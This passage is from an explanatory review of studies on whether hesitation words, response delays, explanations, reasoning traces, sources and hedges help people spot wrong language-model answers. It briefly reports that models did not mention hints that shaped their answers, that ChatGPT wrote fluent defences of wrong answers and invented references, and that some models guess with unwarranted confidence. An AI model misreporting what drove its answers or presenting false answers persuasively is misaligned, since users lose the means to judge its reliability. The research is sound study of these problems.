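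The signs of difficulty in wrong traces depend on the task. On the visual puzzles, Wang found 0.43 more hesitation markers per 1,000 characters in wrong traces than in correct ones, after adjusting for length. On the relational problems, wrong traces contained more repetition instead.

#### Hesitation after the answer is settled

A "wait" in a reasoning trace may also come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off traces after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The probability of the final answer usually rose sharply at a single sentence and then stayed high. On average, one Gemma 4 model reached this point after 13% to 23% of its trace, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

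After the jump, the models often hedged and rechecked the answer, though it hardly ever changed. To test whether this later text mattered, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in it, and gpt-oss-20b still gave its original answer in 95% of runs. When they altered numbers before the jump, it gave its original answer in only 61%.

Hwang and colleagues similarly distinguish a "wait" that comes before the probability of the answer jumps, when the model is still trying alternatives, from one that comes afterwards, when it is checking. A reader sees the same word in both cases, but the later "wait" doesn't show that the model is about to change its answer. It could still be more common after wrong answers than right ones.

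Even an early "wait" can be a good sign. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that a model used "wait" less often when it attempted each question a second time, with the average falling from 67.9 uses to 51.0. But it used the word more often on second attempts that corrected an earlier mistake. Because "wait" accompanies both mistakes and corrections, it can only be a weak predictor of errors.

#### Counting words of doubt

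Braun and colleagues counted how many different words from a published list of uncertainty terms appeared in each trace, a simpler version of what a reader might do. The count's AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.63 across the three models, lower than that of length alone. Among traces of similar length, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

Traces with more words of certainty relative to words of doubt were more often wrong, so a reader who trusted assured language would have done worse than one who ignored it. When the researchers subtracted the number of different certainty words from the number of uncertainty words, the AUC dropped to between 0.33 and 0.42. An AUC below 0.5 means that the score did worse than chance. One reason is that long traces contain more words of every kind, but the pattern persisted in two of the models when length was similar.

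The probabilities a model assigns to its words contain more information. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured the uncertainty of five small models token by token. The level of uncertainty and how it changed over the reasoning trace predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC of up to 0.81. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in traces that led to right answers. Users can't see these probabilities, and many commercial chatbots show them only a summary of the trace.

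Hesitation words may be more useful in short explanations. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label what teachers were doing in classroom conversations and briefly justify each label. Across 30,300 labels, justifications for wrong labels contained more words such as "might" and "could". They were also usually longer, although the reverse was true for one of the six types of label. A program trained on the words in the justifications told right labels from wrong ones 81% of the time.

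That program was trained on thousands of marked examples and could use vocabulary specific to each label, so its success doesn't show that a reader could do as well. Counting hedges can also mistake someone else's doubt for the model's. In one justification that the researchers present as leaking uncertainty, a teacher clarifies a student's idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". That "might" is part of the student's idea and needn't reflect doubt about the label.

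### How users interpret a delay

Tan and colleagues asked 240 people to complete three tasks with the help of GPT-4o, which does not produce a reasoning trace. Roughly half had writing tasks, such as composing a slogan, and the rest had advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. The software held back the start of every reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and each person had the same delay for all their replies. The delay was therefore unrelated to the quality of the reply.

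Participants nevertheless rated the assistant as less thoughtful when it replied quickly. On a scale from 1 to 7, its average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated replies as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 compared with 6.19), but usefulness ratings after 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. Delay had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the information, or on how often they prompted the assistant or copied its text.

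Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits, and 45% said the delay made little or no difference.

People seem to interpret a human pause before an answer in the opposite way. If users also took a reasoning model's long delay as a sign of care when they asked for facts, they would be misled, because the model is more often wrong on questions that need long traces. The experiment does not test this, since a slogan or a piece of advice has no single right answer and nobody judged how likely a reply was to be correct. A friend who takes time over personal advice may also seem thoughtful, so the difference could come from the task rather than from whether the speaker is a machine.

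The design also gave participants no chance to use delay as a sign of doubt about a particular answer. A pause is informative when a speaker who usually answers at once takes longer over one question, but participants who always waited nine seconds could learn only that the assistant was slow. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which responses faster or slower than people had come to expect reduced their confidence, so a sudden delay might have a different effect from a constant one. A direct test would vary the delay between factual questions and ask people how likely each answer was to be right.

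Delays seem to make a worse impression in speech than in text. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people talked aloud with animated characters. Longer delays made the characters seem less competent and made people less willing to talk to them again. People expect faster replies in spoken conversation than in typed messages, which may explain why these results differ from Tan and colleagues'. But judging an agent competent overall is different from judging that one of its answers is right.

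The text shown during the wait may also affect how people judge a chatbot. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had a chatbot display a statement of its aims for five seconds before giving advice on a personal problem. When the statement mentioned expert guidance and evidence, participants saw the chatbot as more competent and trustworthy. A chatbot with no such display seemed to make minimal effort. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every condition, so the display was not evidence of better advice.

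### Pauses and fillers in synthetic voices

A voice assistant can add hesitations that written answers lack. A text-to-speech system trained on recordings of people can reproduce their hesitations along with their voices. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) treats fillers and pauses as spontaneous behaviour and counts how often the system it tests inserts them. But a text-to-speech system typically reads out words that another program has already chosen, so an "um" in its voice can't come from searching for the answer.

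Designers also add fillers on purpose. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a survey, describes a 2009 experiment in which an animated agent said "uh" and "um" to sound more natural. *What makes a good pause?* (2023) reviews research suggesting that fillers may also signal to listeners that the speaker has not finished. An assistant on a slow server could therefore say "um" to stop the user from interrupting. The experiment with animated characters combined delays with conversational fillers, and in such a system a filler would reflect the speed of the server at least as much as the difficulty of the question.

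Listeners seem to interpret these sounds much as they interpret human ones. The survey reports a 2022 study by Kirkland and colleagues in which synthetic speech sounded most confident without fillers and least confident with a filler in the middle of an utterance. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) also reports that the features that make a human voice sound confident, such as faster speech and a lower pitch, also make synthetic speech sound confident. But most of this research measures how confident the speaker sounds, not whether the information is right. Collins and Hahn's participants noticed hedges without changing their view of the source, so listeners could notice an artificial "um" and still accept the answer.

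If listeners do rely on these cues, a synthetic voice can mislead them. Inserted fillers would make them needlessly doubt correct answers, and a smooth voice would make false answers sound well founded. A designer could avoid this by adding a pause or an "um" only when the model's internal confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its answer, is low. Listeners already know how to interpret such hesitation, but how useful it is would depend on how well the model's internal confidence predicts errors.

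## Whether explanations and reasoning traces help users spot errors

Words such as "wait" and "might" are weak signs of error, but a reader can also follow a model's argument and judge whether it supports the answer. Many chatbots show a reasoning trace or a summary of one, and most add some justification to their answers. Traces, summaries and justifications can all serve as explanations, meaning text that supports an answer.

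### Why a good explanation seems to show competence

People find it hard to explain a subject well without knowing it, so a good explanation from a person is evidence of knowledge. Someone who guesses the answer to a physics problem usually can't derive it, so a listener who hears a clear derivation has reason to trust the result. The evaluators in Bower and colleagues' experiment reasoned similarly when they took specific details as a sign of knowledge.

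A language model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why wrong answers were correct, and it produced a paragraph of supporting details every time. They also point out that people tend to favour longer, more detailed explanations, so training on human preferences would encourage models to write them.

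An explanation may also leave out what produced the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that researchers inserted hints into the traces of three reasoning models, using more than 45,000 samples in total. The hints reliably changed the answers, which shows that traces can affect answers. But when the researchers asked the models about this influence, their replies generally did not mention it.

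A user who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need an explanation that accurately describes how the model reached it. A valid proof establishes a theorem regardless of how the mathematician found it. But the user must be able to check the proof, and a mistake in it doesn't show that the answer is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that a model trained only on valid solutions to school mathematics problems still produced invalid traces for 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems. Models trained on traces with some of the words shuffled were nearly as accurate, although none of their traces passed verification.

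### Five ways of presenting an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people who can't solve a problem themselves. They showed each participant, a high school graduate, eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

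Each of five groups had 25 people. One saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of the following:

- **Full trace:** DeepSeek-R1's whole reasoning trace.
- **Summary:** a short version of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- **One-sided explanation:** reasons why the answer was correct, written afterwards by DeepSeek-V3.
- **Two-sided arguments:** reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not, also written by DeepSeek-V3.

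The table shows how often participants accepted right answers (recall), how often they accepted wrong ones, and how often they judged correctly overall.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
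| Two-sided arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Full traces and two-sided arguments led to the same accuracy but had different effects on which answers people accepted. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw a full trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and about as many wrong ones. Those who saw two-sided arguments accepted 7 points more of the right answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones.

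#### What the results support

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Summaries, like two-sided arguments, increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, though by less. With full traces, the acceptance rate was 21 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the same gap as with two-sided arguments. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 4 points, and it raised acceptance of right ones by 14.

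The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call "false trust", was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 41.9% with full traces and 40.9% with two-sided arguments. They nonetheless say that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust.

The study is also too small to rank the formats. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the 95% margin of error for the difference between the lowest and highest accuracies is roughly

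$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.538 \times 0.462}{200} + \frac{0.604 \times 0.396}{200}} \approx 0.097$$

or 10 percentage points. The observed difference was 6.6 points. Even this margin is too narrow, because it treats eight judgements by the same person as independent. For the acceptance of wrong answers, with half as many judgements, the margin is about 14 points, twice the apparent benefit of two-sided arguments. The larger acceptance of right answers with full traces just exceeds its margin, so it is the most credible difference in the table, but it still needs replication.

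If the acceptance rates are roughly right, the better format depends on how accurate the model is. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $a_r$ the share of right answers that people accept and $a_w$ the share of wrong ones. The accuracy of their judgements is then

$$p\,a_r + (1-p)(1-a_w)$$

If a model were right 90% of the time, users would judge its answers correctly 72% of the time with full traces and 66% with two-sided arguments, because rejecting right answers would become the more common mistake. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. People would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be this good, but the example shows why an explanation that encourages doubt doesn't always help.

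#### Explanations that feel helpful

Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the full traces. Yet the one-sided explanations came from a different model, which had been told to defend an answer it had not produced. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) similarly reports that people found DeepSeek-R1's raw traces the hardest to follow and thought summaries and later explanations were more faithful.

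Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found its reasoning trace helpful, compared with 36% when they did not. Finding a trace unhelpful seems to have been a slightly useful warning of error. About 56% of the answers with traces rated unhelpful were wrong, compared with 45% of those with traces rated helpful (calculated from the published figures). But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have rated it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

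### Reasoning traces and self-assessment

A larger experiment found less benefit from traces. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten logical reasoning problems with a chatbot's help. The problems were like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the researchers chose them so that the models got exactly half right. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a full trace before each answer, and another saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer. Participants rated their confidence in each of their own answers and estimated their total score at the end.

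| Measure | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Estimated score out of 10 | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| AUC of confidence in own answers | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |

Summaries made people trust the chatbot more without improving their scores. People who saw full traces also trusted it more, but scored lower. Neither format clearly helped them tell which of their own answers were right, since the small differences in AUC could easily be due to chance.

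The comparison between summaries and answers alone has fewer confounds, because GPT-5 produced both. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b because GPT-5's are hidden. People shown the full traces also had to press a button to see the final answer. Their lower scores could therefore come from the traces, the other model's style or the extra step.

Participants overestimated their scores by about two points, even though a correct estimate earned a bonus. The overestimate was largest among people who saw full traces. They scored lower but gave almost the same estimates as people who saw no trace, so the full traces apparently made them perform worse without their noticing.

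Fernandes and colleagues think that people mistake the ease of reading a coherent text for their own understanding. People who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting overestimated themselves more. Trust had no reliable effect after controlling for this appeal. But full traces and summaries increased the appeal equally, so it can't explain why people overestimated themselves more with full traces than with summaries. The analysis is also correlational, so people may have enjoyed the chatbot more because they believed they had done well.

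Participants' descriptions of how they used the chatbot suggest why many missed errors. In the full-trace group, 35% used it mainly as a source of answers, and 31% let its reasoning guide them through the problem. Only 21% described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the model's, versus 29% in the group shown summaries. Some people found the full traces too long, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

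### When readers can check the reasoning

Explanations can help people find a model's errors if they can check the reasoning. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten LSAT questions, six of which the model answered correctly. People who saw its explanations accepted 89% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. For those who saw only its answers, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. Overall, people answered 72.5% of the questions correctly with explanations and 48.5% without. Copying the model every time would have given 60%.

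The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people first saw the model's answer and then an explanation, in words or as a heatmap. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence had increased.

Explanations of LSAT answers may be easier to check than explanations of visual puzzles because everything the reader needs is in the text. A reader who is told that a premise rules out option B can look at the premise. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate a description back into shapes, which may be nearly as hard as solving the puzzle.

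Fernandes and colleagues also used LSAT-style questions but found no benefit from summaries. Their participants already got 62% right with answers alone, which left less room for improvement, and a summary of a trace may be harder to check than an explanation written for a reader. Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, so their large effect may shrink in a replication.

The format of a reasoning trace can make errors easier to spot, but people don't necessarily prefer the format that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and inserted a single error into some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but these formats led to more false alarms on correct reasoning. Participants detected and located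 errors better with plain step-by-step reasoning.

### Statements of certainty inside an explanation

A sentence about certainty can influence readers as much as a mistake in the reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions, each with a model's answer and a short rationale. Half the rationales contained a deliberate error. Some rationales ended with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with an expression of doubt, and others with neither.

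Participants accepted 96% of answers that expressed certainty, 91% of those that expressed neither certainty nor doubt, and 84% of those that expressed doubt. They accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. The researchers added the statements of certainty regardless of whether the rationale was correct, so participants were responding to a cue unrelated to its correctness. Showing the rationale at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

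Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that people rely somewhat less on an answer when its rationale is flawed, and that an unsupported expression of doubt can have a similar effect. It doesn't show that confident wording makes people accept false answers, because an answer can be correct even when its rationale is flawed. In their example, which asks whether Miami is on the American West Coast, the rationale places Miami in California, but the answer is still a correct "no". Someone who spotted the mistake could reasonably accept the answer, particularly on such an easy question.

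Several participants commented that they became wary when the rationale did not match the answer. Such a mismatch is easier to recognise than a false fact about an unfamiliar subject.

### Contradictions as a warning

Kim and colleagues first noticed that contradictions mattered when they watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. People who saw it contradict itself often asked further questions. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult two-option questions with help from a model called Theta, whose answers were right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

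Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One explanation for the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil included populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. A reader can spot this contradiction without knowing anything about South America.

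Participants accepted 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations, 73% of those with no explanation, and 69.7% of those whose explanations contradicted themselves. This suggests that some people noticed the contradictions, which seem mainly to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanations. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so the difference could partly reflect those particular questions.

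Contradiction is a better cue than fluency because it varies with accuracy, as it did in the reasoning traces that Lee, Dai and colleagues studied. If two statements can't both be true, at least one is false, although the false one may not be the answer. But the absence of a contradiction provides little reassurance, since 9 of the 21 consistent explanations (43%) in Kim and colleagues' material supported wrong answers. Contradictions may be rarer in ordinary use than when a model is told to defend a false answer, because it may then include correct facts that conflict with that answer.

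### Sources as evidence outside the model

A source can help readers spot errors that a contradiction doesn't reveal, because they can compare the answer with evidence the model did not write. Kim and colleagues' table shows how explanations and sources differed in their effects on agreement with Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
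|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

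When half of Theta's answers were wrong, participants did best with sources alone, getting 52.6% right, compared with 47.7% with explanations alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, they would have got 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both sources and explanations. Kim and colleagues also note that removing explanations can reduce overall accuracy when the model knows much more than the user.

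Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the model's answer was wrong, people who opened at least one source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Part of this difference may be because more careful people are more likely to click. Almost two-thirds of those who clicked still kept the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

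Bad sources could therefore do harm. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants were more confident in their answers with sources than without (5.43 compared with 4.92 on a seven-point scale). Some said that links alone made Theta's answers more credible. A broken link would have the same effect on someone who never opens it. Kim and colleagues cite research finding that AI search engines often gave sources that did not support their statements, and a case in which ChatGPT invented medical references.

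Readers can open a link to see whether the page exists, and read the page to see whether it supports the claim. Neither step reveals a mistake that the model has repeated from the page, because the source and the answer agree. To discover the mistake, readers would need a second source that did not copy the first.

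## Whether a model's hedges match its confidence

When a friend says "I think it was 1961", the hedge suggests they are less sure than usual. A language model can write the same sentence, but the hedge helps a user only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

A model's hedges match its confidence when its wording conveys as much confidence as the model has internally. Researchers can estimate internal confidence from how often the model repeats an answer when asked again. The confidence that wording conveys to a reader is its decisiveness. For example, "It was 1961" is more decisive than "it may have been 1961". Better hedging can fix a mismatch between decisiveness and internal confidence, but the wording can still mislead readers if the internal confidence doesn't match the model's accuracy.

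### Faithful calibration

Faithful calibration is agreement between decisiveness and internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. The usual way of measuring it comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They treat a response as a series of claims. To estimate the internal confidence $C$ in a claim, they ask the model the same question 20 more times and take the share of answers that don't contradict the claim. A second model acts as a judge and estimates the decisiveness $D$, which is the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. For a response with $N$ claims, the faithfulness score is

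$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |D_n - C_n|$$

Suppose that a weak model answers two questions, and that readers take "very likely" to mean 85%.

| Answer | Internal confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is very likely Sydney." | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | No |
| "The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana." | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes |

The first answer is wrong, but its wording is perfectly faithful because the model names Sydney in 17 of the 20 further answers. The second is right, but its wording doesn't reflect that half of the further answers name another city. A user can learn from faithful wording how consistently the model would give the same answer, but can't use it to detect an error that the model makes every time.

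A simple average of these scores would flatter a blunt model on easy questions, where plain statements match its high confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten equal bins by internal confidence, average the faithfulness in each bin, and then average the bins:

$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\bar{F}_b$$

The name stands for conditional mean faithful generation. A perfect match scores 1. If a model always sounds certain, $D$ is 1 and its faithfulness equals its internal confidence, which averages 0.5 over the bins.

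Yona and colleagues use 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to internal confidence, but some such wording scores higher. A model that presented every answer as an even bet would have a $D$ of 0.5. This would differ from its internal confidence by 0.25 on average, giving a score of 0.75, although readers could not tell from its hedges which answers to doubt. A model may therefore score between 0.5 and 0.75 just by hedging more, even if it doesn't hedge more on the answers it is less confident in. Checking whether it does also requires the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence.

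### How often models hedge when they should

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. When the instructions didn't mention uncertainty, none of the models hedged, and their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. But on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, even the most confident model's average internal confidence was only about 0.8.

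*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, covered 16 models and 10 datasets. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, their average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. If a model's confidence falls mostly in a few bins, its score depends heavily on which bins contain answers and how the researchers treat the empty ones, so a score well below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the model's wording was worse than always sounding certain.

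Those models are now old, but a test of newer ones also found little hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) compared hedges with accuracy in five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a necessary detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers.

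These models' hedged answers were thus more likely to be wrong, but three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56. The raters treated "likely" and "generally" as showing no more doubt than a plain statement, which may have hidden some of the information in the wording. The instructions also called for concise answers, which could have discouraged hedging.

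When a question lacked a necessary detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and only 6% of those answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. The models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Whether models use hedges in their own way

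A model's hedges could be useful even if it didn't use them as people do. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, its users could learn to read "perhaps" as 90%, just as they could with a friend who always says "maybe" and is nearly always right.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences where it used that hedge. They then measured how far this average was from the model's internal confidence in new sentences with the same hedge, both on the same dataset and on different ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the models.

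| Model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 29 |

Someone who had learned exactly how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question would therefore misjudge the model's confidence by an average of 26 points on another kind.

The models' confidence also varied little from one hedge to another. For GPT-5, the standard deviation of confidence across hedges was 16% of the average, or about 13 points if the average were 80%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 8%, or about 6 points at the same average. Liu and Cohan report that the models' internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1, so there were differences to express, but a few extreme values could produce that range. If a strong model is very confident in nearly every answer, its hedges can't differ much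 on average, however well it chooses them.

Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order from one dataset to another, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges. Without that category, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Users of these models would learn more from whether an answer contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains.

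### Doubt in reasoning traces

Chatbots' plain answers usually express too little doubt, but reasoning traces can express too much. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) scored seven models step by step on mathematics, science, law and other subjects. They compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained further on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, with internal confidence estimated from token probabilities. The last column gives a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model uses.

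| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Training on the traces made both models sound much less certain, but internal confidence rose slightly in one and fell by less than a tenth in the other. Similarly, Scalena and colleagues found that models often keep hedging after they have settled on an answer.

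Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. Gani and colleagues compared the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with a version of the same base model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On a set of expert-level questions, the R1-trained version scored 0.79 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.55, because the R1-trained version sounded more certain but was less confident internally. How faithfully a model's wording reflects its confidence seems to depend on the details of its training, so a user can't infer it just from knowing that the model reasons.

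The score also depends on how researchers estimate the model's internal confidence. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence estimated from whether the model would repeat its reasoning steps. A model may not have a single level of confidence that its words could match.

### Whether prompting or training improves the match

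The simplest remedy is to ask the model to hedge when it is unsure. In Yona and colleagues' tests, this raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but most models improved little. How decisively the models answered was still only weakly correlated with their internal confidence, so they hedged some answers they were sure of and stated others plainly despite doubt. Liu and colleagues tried four such instructions. Even with the best one for each dataset, the 16 models averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. All these scores are below the 0.75 that a model would get by saying every answer had a 50% chance of being right.

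Liu and colleagues developed MetaFaith, which gives a model more elaborate instructions. Some tell the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. MetaFaith improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request 83% of the time. However, Liu and Cohan later found that a prompt of this kind made hedges harder to tell apart by internal confidence in all four models they tested. The relative spread across hedges fell from 22% to 15% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 29% to 13% in Llama 3.1 8B. Both results would follow if the prompt made models hedge more often but less selectively, because cMFG can reward a model for that. Gani and colleagues found that similar prompts improved reasoning models' accuracy but hardly changed how well their hedges matched their confidence.

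Asking a model to hedge can still make its wording a better guide to which answers are wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) converted models' hedges into confidence scores and measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones (the AUC). Asking GPT-5 mini to hedge raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.67 on PopQA, from 0.54 to 0.60 on a set of search queries, and from 0.76 to 0.81 on SimpleQA, a set of harder questions. The scores count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some of this information came from "I don't know" rather than from hedges.

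Training improves faithfulness more than asking a model to hedge does. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked a model each of 5,654 questions ten times and measured how far its answers agreed. They added a hedge to each answer according to that agreement, such as "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and trained the model on the results. Before training, their three models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, scored 0.52 or 0.53 for faithfulness on PopQA, and 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to hedge. After training, they scored 0.71 to 0.79. The researchers tested one model on two further datasets. Its gain carried over, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

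Even 0.79 is only slightly above the score for constant even bets. The trained models probably did better than that comparison suggests, because their training examples tied each hedge to the level of agreement. One trained model's answers included that it was "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else* and "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. The second answer is faithful but odd, because a person who thought a name unlikely would normally say "I don't know" instead of offering it.

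None of this helps when the model is confidently wrong, as with Sydney in the example. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore match wording to accuracy. Their system first corrects the model's confidence using questions with known answers. It then looks up hedges that convey the corrected level and has a model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58%, but other language models, not people, judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded.

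### Why models hedge as they do

A model first learns to hedge from human writing, in which "probably" expresses the author's doubt. But the model may know a fact that most people would hedge, or be unsure of one that experts state flatly. If it copies human phrasing, it will tend to hedge where people do. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites a suggestion that models also learn to hedge from online forums, where answers often contain hedges.

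Post-training may then discourage hedging. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who rate examples prefer confident, fluent answers, and that the automatic scorers used in this stage reproduce that preference. Liu and colleagues' results give this explanation little direct support. When not asked to hedge, two base models scored 0.45 and 0.47, and their post-trained versions scored slightly higher, at 0.51 and 0.52. Scores this close to 0.5 are weak evidence either way, but they don't suggest that the base models' hedges matched their confidence well before post-training.

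Kalai and colleagues, as described earlier, blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Imagine two models that know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 300, while the other guesses and gets 60 of them right. The guesser wins 760 to 700 despite making 240 errors, so developers have a reason to prefer it. If the test deducted one point for each error, the guesser would lose 700 to 520.

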